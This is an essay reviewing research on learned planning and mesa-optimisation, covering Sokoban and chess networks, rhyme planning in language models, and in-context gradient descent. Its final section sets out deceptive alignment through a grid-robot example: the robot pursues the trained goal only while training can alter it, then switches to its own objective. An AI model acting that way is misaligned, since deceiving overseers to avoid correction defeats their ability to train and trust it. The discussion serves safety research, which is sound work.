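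A test that looks for complete candidate solutions would miss a search over constraints. If a chess network narrows its options by looking for threats, its candidates are threats, so even an accurate probe for complete lines of play would find nothing. The test could also miss a search that solves a simplified version of the problem first, because the intermediate results might not refer to the final goal.

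A negative result is weak evidence against search if the test often misses it. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher thinks it 50% likely that a network searches, and that the test has a 40% chance of detecting search when it is present and never gives a false alarm. After a negative result, the probability of search is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. If the test had a 90% chance of detecting search, the same result would lower the probability to about 9%.

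A negative result is much more informative when researchers know how often their test detects search that is present. They could estimate this by trying the test on networks known to perform search, though search that people have built in may be unusually easy to read. It also helps to choose tasks where the possible parts of a search are known in advance. NicholasKees and janus suggest mazes and chess, where researchers can test for threats, dead ends and intermediate squares as well as complete plans.

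## Planning found in Sokoban and chess networks

Sokoban suits this kind of test because it resembles a maze and programmers already know how to search it. The player walks through a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. They can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. They gave it no model of the rules, no planning algorithm and no solutions to copy. It received an image of the level and a reward, mostly for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step.

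Their main network, DRC(3,3), has three layers that run three times before each move, for nine steps of computation. It is recurrent, so its internal state carries over to the next move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the level. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Information travels one square at a time, except through a shortcut that shares averages and maxima across the whole grid.

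### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the agent's behavior. After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels, while a large network without recurrence solved 96%. The agent had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, to give it more time to compute before moving, improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a 4.7% gain when the network processes the first image ten times.

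A lookup table gains nothing from extra time, so a network's improvement with extra time is some evidence that its computation continues from one step to the next. But a network that gradually improved a single heuristic estimate might also benefit.

The repeated layers helped the network learn quickly, but they weren't essential. A version with nine different layers, each used once per move, learned more slowly but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for the network with repeated layers. It also solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of computing. A programmed tree search guided by a small network solved 94% of the hardest levels but took 10 hours.

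In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) later looked inside the network and found a representation of the agent's plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead and affected what it did. They also noticed that the agent often walks in circles at the start of a level. This slightly reduces its reward but gives it more time to compute, and they showed that training encourages the habit.

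In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to watch plans form and found that altering the plans changed the agent's behaviour. During training, the plans appeared at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation. The researchers thought the procedure resembled a bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, and that it extended many paths in parallel.

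### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the procedure at the level of individual weights. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, store future moves. In a path channel for "down", a high number on a square means the agent will push a box down when the box reaches that square. Other path channels store the agent's own future steps, and some combine several directions.

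Some channels represent moves in roughly the next ten steps, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first, and then the second push moves to the short-term channel.

Suppose a box has to travel two squares down and two squares right to reach its target. The network starts by raising the activity in the path channels next to the box and next to the target. Its weights then extend each path by copying activity to the neighbouring square. Activity in the "down" channel spreads downwards from the box, while activity in the "right" channel spreads to the left from the target, because a box arriving from the left must have been moving right. Other weights let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so paths tend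 to go straight until something blocks them. When the two paths meet, the network has a complete route.

Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The same weights that extend a path also carry these negative numbers back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets another route take over. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target turned right and ran into a wall. The negative numbers spread back to an earlier junction, and the path then took the other branch and joined the path from the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and tried to plan through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, this intervention prevented the erasure 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure may be partly due to other uses of negative numbers in the short-term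 channels, such as competition between directions.

On any one square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so only the strongest soon remains active. This competition lets the network choose between routes that are both possible. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right and the other right then down. Both appeared in the network's activations at first, with similar strength, and within two steps the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When they removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

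The network therefore applies one small procedure repeatedly across the grid. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that maze-solving networks would not do this. The result is evidence against that prediction, although the design of DRC(3,3) makes repetition easy.

### Testing the explanation

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current image. The channels could then still respond to the present position but retained no earlier information. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tried a random 37 of them, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

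They also edited channels to make the agent take a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits based on the earlier probes worked 82.5% and 20.7% of the time, respectively. The researchers attribute these lower rates to the probes also picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan, the usual weakness of probes.

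A further test used the explanation to repair a failure. The network trained only on 10×10 levels. It could solve one particular layout, which requires backtracking, at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40, because the activity in a path faded as the path grew longer. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that maintain and extend paths, and the network then solved the 40×40 version. (The network's output stage fits only 10×10 levels, so on larger ones a small probe read the next move from its activations.)

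The size of the weight increase matters. Suppose each extension passes on 80% of a path's strength, so about 11% remains after ten squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, and about 66% remains after ten squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activity grows with every square and bad paths become hard to erase. The real network is more complicated, but it failed in a similar way. The paper's main text gives the successful factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.

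The same method also let the network solve a zig-zag layout at sizes up to 25×25, whereas the original network failed above 15×15. The strengthened network still failed on much larger levels, but its successes are good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used the mechanism to diagnose the failure and then fixed it without further training.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, had much the same structure. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and weights that extend paths, and most had a clear pattern of competition between directions. So the procedure isn't specific to one training run, though all five networks share a design well suited to grids.

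The explanation is also incomplete. It does not cover how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, and 21 channels have no clear meaning. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with an external tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the policy network, which proposes moves. This network chooses each move in a single forward pass and still has a Lichess rating above 2600.

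The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge by pattern alone, so from about 900,000 puzzles they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version of it did not. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves. If Leela finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

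The first evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original one, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, patching the most important one reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

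The second line of evidence shows how the information travels. One attention head often carries it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention values, and setting just this one to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Leela also has heads that follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. This suggests that Leela uses these heads to work out what the piece would do after it arrived.

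Third, a simple probe predicted the third move in Leela's best line of play with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights. The probe was therefore probably not working out the moves itself.

These results are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show how often Leela does this in ordinary play, because the researchers chose unusually tactical positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply captures on the square where the first move landed, usually because that move was a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

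The experiments also followed only the best line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances, and that it processes several possible sequences of moves. How far it looks ahead varies a lot from position to position. Working forward through seven moves one at a time and then back would take at least fourteen of its fifteen layers, so a more parallel method seems more likely.

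### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Look-ahead does not always decide the move. In the layer-by-layer readings described earlier, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move was the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. These puzzles are not rare, since similar filters produced 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line ends in checkmate.

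Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three earlier analyses on the forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead had failed and the intermediate layers had found the right move only by chance. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, the same attention connection carried information back from it, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

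That shows look-ahead was present, but not that it produced the discarded solution. To test this more directly, they took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still in first place one layer before the end. Cutting the attention connection knocked the move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all of that head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. Look-ahead was therefore necessary in a good share of these puzzles. In the others, it may have used other connections, or heuristics alone may have found the move.

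The change usually happens in the final feed-forward layer, since the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles. The discarded moves are mostly aggressive. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. They measured such preferences with scores that an older version of Stockfish uses for things like king safety and threats. For a score c, the preference of a layer is

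Δc = Σ<sub>m</sub> π(m) [c(s<sub>m</sub>) − c(s)],

where s is the current position, s<sub>m</sub> is the position after move m, and π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to that move. For example, suppose a quiet move improves protection against threats by 10 points and a sacrifice worsens it by 30. A layer that gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% has a preference of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. At 50% each, it would be −10. Leela's later layers put increasing weight on the safety of its own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

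The researchers then steered the activations just before the final layer to reduce the network's response to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

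This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the problem, but it doesn't show that steering only removes an obstacle. With the same change, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer. Puzzles reward bold moves much more often than ordinary games do, so making the network bolder in general would raise its puzzle score too.

Leela's value head is a second output that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after Leela's chosen move as worse than the position after the correct one. It evaluated those positions in separate passes, after each move had been made. For the puzzle position itself, it gave an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. So the two outputs don't contradict each other within a single pass. Leela can identify a good position when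 given it as input, but in the forgotten puzzles it does not fully use this ability when choosing a move.

The training objective doesn't explain the mistake either. The policy network is trained to predict how often a tree search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. They think such positions probably never occurred in training, and that Leela learned a preference for safety that is sensible in ordinary games but wrong here. An observer who had found the look-ahead and assumed that it controlled the output would have mispredicted Leela's move in each of these puzzles.

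### The two networks and the 2019 definition

The table splits the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* into three parts.

| Part of the definition | Sokoban network | Leela's policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Considers several candidates | Yes, as partial paths | Probably, in some positions |
| Evaluates them | Yes, roughly, by strength of activation | Works out consequences, but the experiments found no scores for whole lines |
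| Represents its objective explicitly | Doubtful | No evidence |

The Sokoban network can have two candidate routes active at once, and one then eliminates the other. It extends and prunes paths before they are finished, rather than listing complete plans and scoring them one by one.

The evidence that Leela considers several candidate moves comes mainly from Cruz. The other experiments are also compatible with look-ahead that involves little search, in which the network examines one promising line and, if that line turns out badly, falls back on a safe move chosen by heuristics.

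The Sokoban network's evaluation is easier to find. Targets and obstacles feed positive and negative activity into the paths, and the network takes the stronger path. A path's strength does not measure reward, and the network seems to choose whichever path connects first. In normal play this is usually the shortest path, since all paths grow at about the same speed. In one experiment, researchers started the network with two partly built plans, a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, even though every step reduces reward. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

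An explicit objective is the hardest part to find in either network. The Sokoban network has channels that mark the target squares, and it plans towards those squares wherever they are. The goal of putting boxes on targets is spread across the weights that start paths at targets and extend them, and does not appear as a separate criterion that the network applies to finished plans. Leela's value head looks more like an explicit objective because it estimates the chance of winning, but the policy network does not choose its move by comparing the value head's ratings of the positions that would follow. A simple program that compared those ratings for just two moves, Leela's choice and the correct one, would pick the correct one in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles.

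### What each network's training adds

Leela is a weaker example of search arising on its own because its training directly rewarded imitating a search. According to Jenner and colleagues, this version learned by supervised training on the results of tree searches run by an earlier model. The training data included the moves the search favoured but not the lines it explored, so training still had to find some internal way to predict those results. Even so, Leela is weaker evidence about what networks learn on tasks where no search produced the answers.

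Jenner and colleagues point out that the chess transformer Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations resembles Leela in design and strength, and so may also have learned internal look-ahead or search. If so, a network trained to amortise a search learned to do some direct optimisation itself.

The Sokoban network is better evidence in this respect, because its training included no planner to imitate. But Sokoban strongly favours planning, and the network's layout matches the grid on which it has to plan, neither of which is true to the same degree for ordinary text.

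### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work establishes that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", which they define as an AI that optimises a goal and is itself the product of an optimiser. The claim is reasonable by that definition, because the network was trained by gradient descent, and it compares possible routes and selects one that gets a box to a target.

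The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser also requires an explicit objective, and according to the slides, the researchers can identify only "sort of a value function". The network meets the requirement for search much better than this one. It is probably the clearest known case of a network that learned to plan without a planner to copy, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is a mesa-optimiser in the original sense.

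The missing objective makes the two-route experiment hard to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the network's indifference to length as a harmless difference between what it learned to value and what training rewarded. On this reading, the reward favours short routes, the network's goal is any route that connects, and the two normally lead to the same behaviour. That would be a mild case of pseudo-alignment. But one could equally say that the network has a rough procedure for finding short routes, which the researchers broke by giving one path a head start it would never have in normal play. The goal would then be the intended one, and the search would be at fault. If the network stored its goal separately from its search, researchers could inspect the goal to see which reading was right. But both are built into the same weights, so the experiment can't distinguish a wrong goal from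 an imperfect search.

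## Planning and optimisation found in language models

The Sokoban network's goal is spread across its weights, but a language model's immediate goal can be a single word. The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end on a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A model could start writing the line and look for a rhyme when it gets to the end, or it could pick the word first and write towards it.

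Jack Lindsey and others at the AI company Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, sometimes picks a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first study of implicit planning in poetry.

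When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often. It also changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the line ended in "green". In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" feature made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

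This is good evidence that the model represented a future word and used it to write the words before it. But it doesn't show that the model compared possible lines. Several words that rhyme and fit the context could become active together, and the model could use the most active one, much as a classifier picks the label with the highest score. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

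### "A" or "an"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked in open models for the same two effects, on the later word and on the words leading up to it. They used the Qwen-3 family, which let them compare models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The simplest task needs very little planning. A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The article comes before the noun, so the model can choose it reliably only if it already has some idea of the noun.

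All the models usually got "a" right, because it is the more common article. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion got some of the "an" cases right, and the one with 14 billion got more than 80% of them right. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could find the answer. In a similar task about how many dogs remain after some have left, they could work out that the answer was 1 and still write "there are 1 dog".

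The "accountant" features come from the 14-billion-parameter model, where they activate other features that favour "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero, the models wrote "an" correctly less often. When they multiplied those features by five where a model had failed, it did much better on "an", and this held even for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the planned noun's features had much effect where the right article was "a", so the models seem to write "a" by default and use the planned noun mainly to switch to "an".

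The "accountant" feature must raise the probability of "an" mostly through the intermediate features that choose an article, rather than directly, because the effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen boosted the feature while holding all the others fixed. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning, but that is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found a similar mechanism. So the 14-billion-parameter model plans by their definition, but it plans only one word past the article.

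### Longer plans in couplets

Planning the rhyme in a couplet requires looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked each smaller model to add a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme. Its internal features suggest that it mostly begins the second line without planning for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyming sound forward just in time for the last word.

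At the end of the first line, the researchers then replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, a fair rate given that they often fail to rhyme anyway. The middle of the line changed too, but these changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. When the researchers removed the last word and let the model choose it again, still steering towards the new rhyme, it was as likely to find that rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. So the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned backwards from it. There were a few exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that became active before a model wrote "in the night".

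Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage planning, because the training text always supplies the correct previous words. A model that would have written "a" before "accountant" is still given "an", so its mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, a model has to continue from its mistakes, which might encourage more planning.

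Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion using a different measure. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one rhyme and those ending in the other. Adding 1.5 times this difference at a single token usually changed the rhyme. One line by Gemma2 9B ended "where true joy will sing" without steering and "bathed in a golden light" with it.

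Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of the line led up to the rhyme by deleting the first line and the rhyming line's last word, then letting the model complete what remained. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines generally did about as well as unsteered ones. They conclude that all 23 models plan to some extent, though the smaller ones plan less.

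Both results could be right. Without the first line, the model has only the middle of the second line as input, so even a weak hint in those words will have a detectable effect. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had the first line, and the hint made no noticeable difference. The hint may also come from the line's subject rather than its rhyme. Lines that end in "light" or "night" are often about light or darkness, so an average over such lines may reflect their subject as well as their sound.

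### Where the plan is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They took activations from a prompt whose first line ended in one word, such as "fear", and patched them into a prompt that ended in another, such as "fright". Patching at the rhyme word changed the rhyme in most of the models. Patching at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where it worked 63% of the time at the best layer. (They used only five pairs of prompts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%.)

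In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads carry the information, and patching only their contribution recovered about 90% of the effect. In the other models, the rhyme continued to depend directly on the rhyme word as the line was generated. In the largest of them, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but that information had almost no effect on the output.

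The location matters because patching at the rhyme word, especially in an early layer, is close to editing the prompt. An effect there shows that the model uses the rhyme, which it must do to write a couplet, but not that it has chosen a word to end on. Most of the steering in *What's the Plan?* also worked at the rhyme word and in the lower layers. Only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly to steering at the line break. These two models and Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore provide the best evidence of a stored plan, though the Gemma models may store only a sound rather than a particular word.

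The evidence from other kinds of text is weaker. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to write lists of 60 random guesses at adults' heights. A simple regression on the models' activations could predict the next few guesses, but was much less accurate further ahead. Its predictions three guesses ahead improved over the course of the list, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

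Yan and colleagues think the models settle on a plan as they write more. But the models always wrote their most likely next token, which can make a list repetitive and therefore predictable without any plan. The researchers did not alter the activations, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

All the models in these studies are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, and Maar and colleagues found more planning in models further trained to follow instructions. Stronger models may therefore plan further ahead, but these experiments can't show how far.

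### Learning from a prompt by gradient descent

Other researchers have looked directly for an optimisation process inside transformers by studying in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt without any change to the weights. For example, if a prompt lists several English words with their French translations, a language model can often translate the next word in the list. One hypothesis is that the forward pass itself performs some training, by taking gradient steps to reduce a loss on the examples.

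Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single attention layer can take one such step for linear regression. Suppose a prompt contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. To fit a line y = wx, we can minimise half the average squared error:

L(w) = ¼ [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²].

At w = 0 the loss is 5 and the gradient is −5. A step of size η = 0.2 raises w to 1 and reduces the loss to 1.25. The prediction for x = 3 is then 3, halfway to the right answer of 6.

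An attention layer can get the same prediction without computing w. It multiplies the new x by the x of each example, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It then uses these products to weight the y values and multiplies the total by η/N, where N is the number of examples:

(0.2/2) × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3.

The two methods agree because one gradient step from zero always gives the prediction

ŷ = (η/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>new</sub>).

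This is a sum over the examples, weighted by how well each one matches the new input, and attention computes sums of this kind. The equivalence is exact only for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that normally makes the weights positive and add up to 1.

The same layer also subtracts its predictions of 1 and 2 for the two examples from their y values, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer can repeat the calculation on these errors. It adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5, and a second gradient step would give the same result. Each layer takes one step, so the number of layers limits the number of steps, as it does for search.

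### What trained transformers learn

Training found suitable weights in one simple experiment, though it may not always do so even when they exist. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network with one linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. Its loss matched that of a single gradient step with the best step size, even on inputs larger or smaller than those in training. After a simple rescaling, its weights were so close to the hand-built ones that a network using the average of the two sets did equally well.

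According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and others proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that the best possible weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient so that one step makes more progress. The proof describes the optimum of training, and the experiments show that training reaches it in practice.

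Language models learn to predict text, not to solve regression problems. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, came closer to this by training transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest case, each element was a list of numbers s<sub>t</sub>, and the next was

s<sub>t+1</sub> = W s<sub>t</sub> + noise.

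Each sequence used a new random matrix W, so a network could not memorise W and had to estimate it from the sequence so far. The first layer of the trained networks joined each element to the one before it, which turned the sequence into input-output examples. Later layers gradually improved the prediction.

As a sequence grew longer, the error of transformers with three and seven attention layers fell almost exactly like the error of three and seven steps, respectively, of a gradient-based algorithm that the researchers had derived. The match is more convincing because they had tuned the algorithm to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the networks. Networks trained on these sequences could solve ordinary regression problems in a prompt, though not optimally, because the first layer also paired each y with the unrelated x that followed it.

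Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned process a mesa-optimiser. In one respect it fits the 2019 definition better than the Sokoban network does, because the researchers can write down the loss it reduces, which is the squared error on the sequence so far. But the network does not need to calculate that loss. In the worked example above, the objective appears only in how the layer combines the numbers, so it is doubtful that the network represents it explicitly.

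The process also improves a single estimate rather than choosing among several. These networks do search in the sense used by Hubinger and colleagues, who count gradient descent as a search through possible weights, but not in Vendrov's narrower sense.

### The dispute over ordinary language models

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models might rely on similar mechanisms, though they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of it. In 2023, Damai Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt, so the examples change its activations in much the same way as training its weights on them would.

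*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and added a control, a network with random weights that can't learn from its prompt. On one task, the similarity between the two kinds of change was only 0.05 in the trained model and 0.09 in the random network, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. The trained model did better on a second measure, based on attention, in three of the five tasks compared.

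Deutch and colleagues also gave a reason to expect in-context learning to differ from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts early layers using information from later ones, which a forward pass cannot do. A version of gradient descent with the same restriction matched in-context learning better, though the similarity was still low.

The regression studies support the claim that some weights would make a transformer learn from its prompt by gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas the order of examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer considerably. In experiments on LLaMA-7B, gradient descent and learning from the prompt also changed the model's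 predictions in different ways.

The argument from order rules out an exact equivalence with standard gradient descent, but a model could still use an approximate version, or one that takes the examples in turn. Shen and colleagues also point out that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, some of the hand-built weight matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are not. This argument is weaker, because many different weights can carry out the same step, and a large model might do it in a small part of its activations while using the rest for something else.

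Neither paper contradicts the results on artificial sequences. Shen and colleagues describe the equivalence in real language models as an open hypothesis, which seems right given this evidence.

### An optimiser built in by design

A developer who wants a language model to contain an optimiser can also put one there. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, designed a recurrent language model that solves regression problems as it reads. Its Mesa layers turn every token into a key k and a value v, and then find the matrix that best predicts the values from the keys:

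Φ̂<sub>t</sub> = argmin<sub>Φ</sub> ½ Σ<sub>i≤t</sub> ζ<sub>ti</sub> ‖v<sub>i</sub> − Φk<sub>i</sub>‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦ<sup>⊤</sup>).

The factor ζ<sub>ti</sub> can give older tokens less weight, and the last term penalises large entries in Φ. With the two examples from the regression problem, equal weights and almost no penalty, a single layer would find w = 2 and give the right answer, 6. The layer finds the solution using a standard method, conjugate gradient. It can stop when the remaining error is small enough, so some sequences take more steps than others.

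Von Oswald and colleagues trained versions with up to a billion parameters. These predicted text better than earlier recurrent models and than transformers with the same basic design. They were worse than transformers at recalling details from the prompt and needed more computation than other recurrent models.

MesaNet contains an optimiser with an explicit objective, but people wrote the solver, so MesaNet is not evidence that training would produce an optimiser. Training determines the keys and values, and therefore what the solver fits. The objective measures how well a layer can recover values from keys for tokens the model has already read, which is very different from a plan for what to write.

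### Future words, alternatives and internal losses

Studies of language models mainly use "planning" to mean that a model represents a future word and that this representation affects the text before it. Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimisation" to mean a process that reduces an internal loss. A system can have either without the other, and neither requires it to compare alternatives.

| Model | Represents a future word or rhyme | Compares alternatives | Reduces an internal loss |
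|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in some poems | Has two candidate words active; no evidence that it evaluates both | Not tested |
| Qwen-3 14B | Yes, but seldom plans far ahead | Not shown | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes, at least the rhyme | Not shown | Not tested |
| LLaMA-7B, learning from a prompt | Not tested | Not tested | Disputed |
| Small transformers trained on regression or artificial sequences | Not applicable | No, they improve one estimate | Yes |
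| MesaNet | Not tested | No, its solver improves one estimate | Yes, by design |

The evidence that the language model compares options is much weaker than it is for the Sokoban network, where researchers watched two routes compete. A similar experiment on couplets would have to show that the model gives up "rabbit" when the line leading to it would turn out badly, not just that it prefers "rabbit" to "habit".

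## Which risk arguments depend on learned search

An estimate of misalignment risk usually has to cover how likely training is to produce a misaligned optimiser, how that system would act in new situations, and whether developers would detect it in time. Each of these can depend on assumptions about the learned algorithm.

The case for expecting an optimiser at all often rests on the compression argument, which is specifically about search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in new situations because it computes its actions from that objective. In those situations, a network of heuristics might pursue the same objective, a different one, or no coherent objective. A developer who inspects a network for candidate plans and a criterion that ranks them could approve a dangerous network that has neither.

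Prevention has a similar problem. Hubinger and colleagues thought that penalising running time would make mesa-optimisers less likely, but warned that it could make any that arise less aligned. Working out how each action serves the base objective takes a lot of computation, so a network penalised for running time may do better with a built-in proxy. People, for example, care about food and pain directly, without calculating how these affect the number of children they will have. The penalty would also do little about misaligned networks that don't search.

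### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment with a robot on a 3×3 grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the robot only after the first two. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, its objective stays the same and it can go to B in the other three. The robot therefore achieves its own objective more often if it goes to A until training ends.

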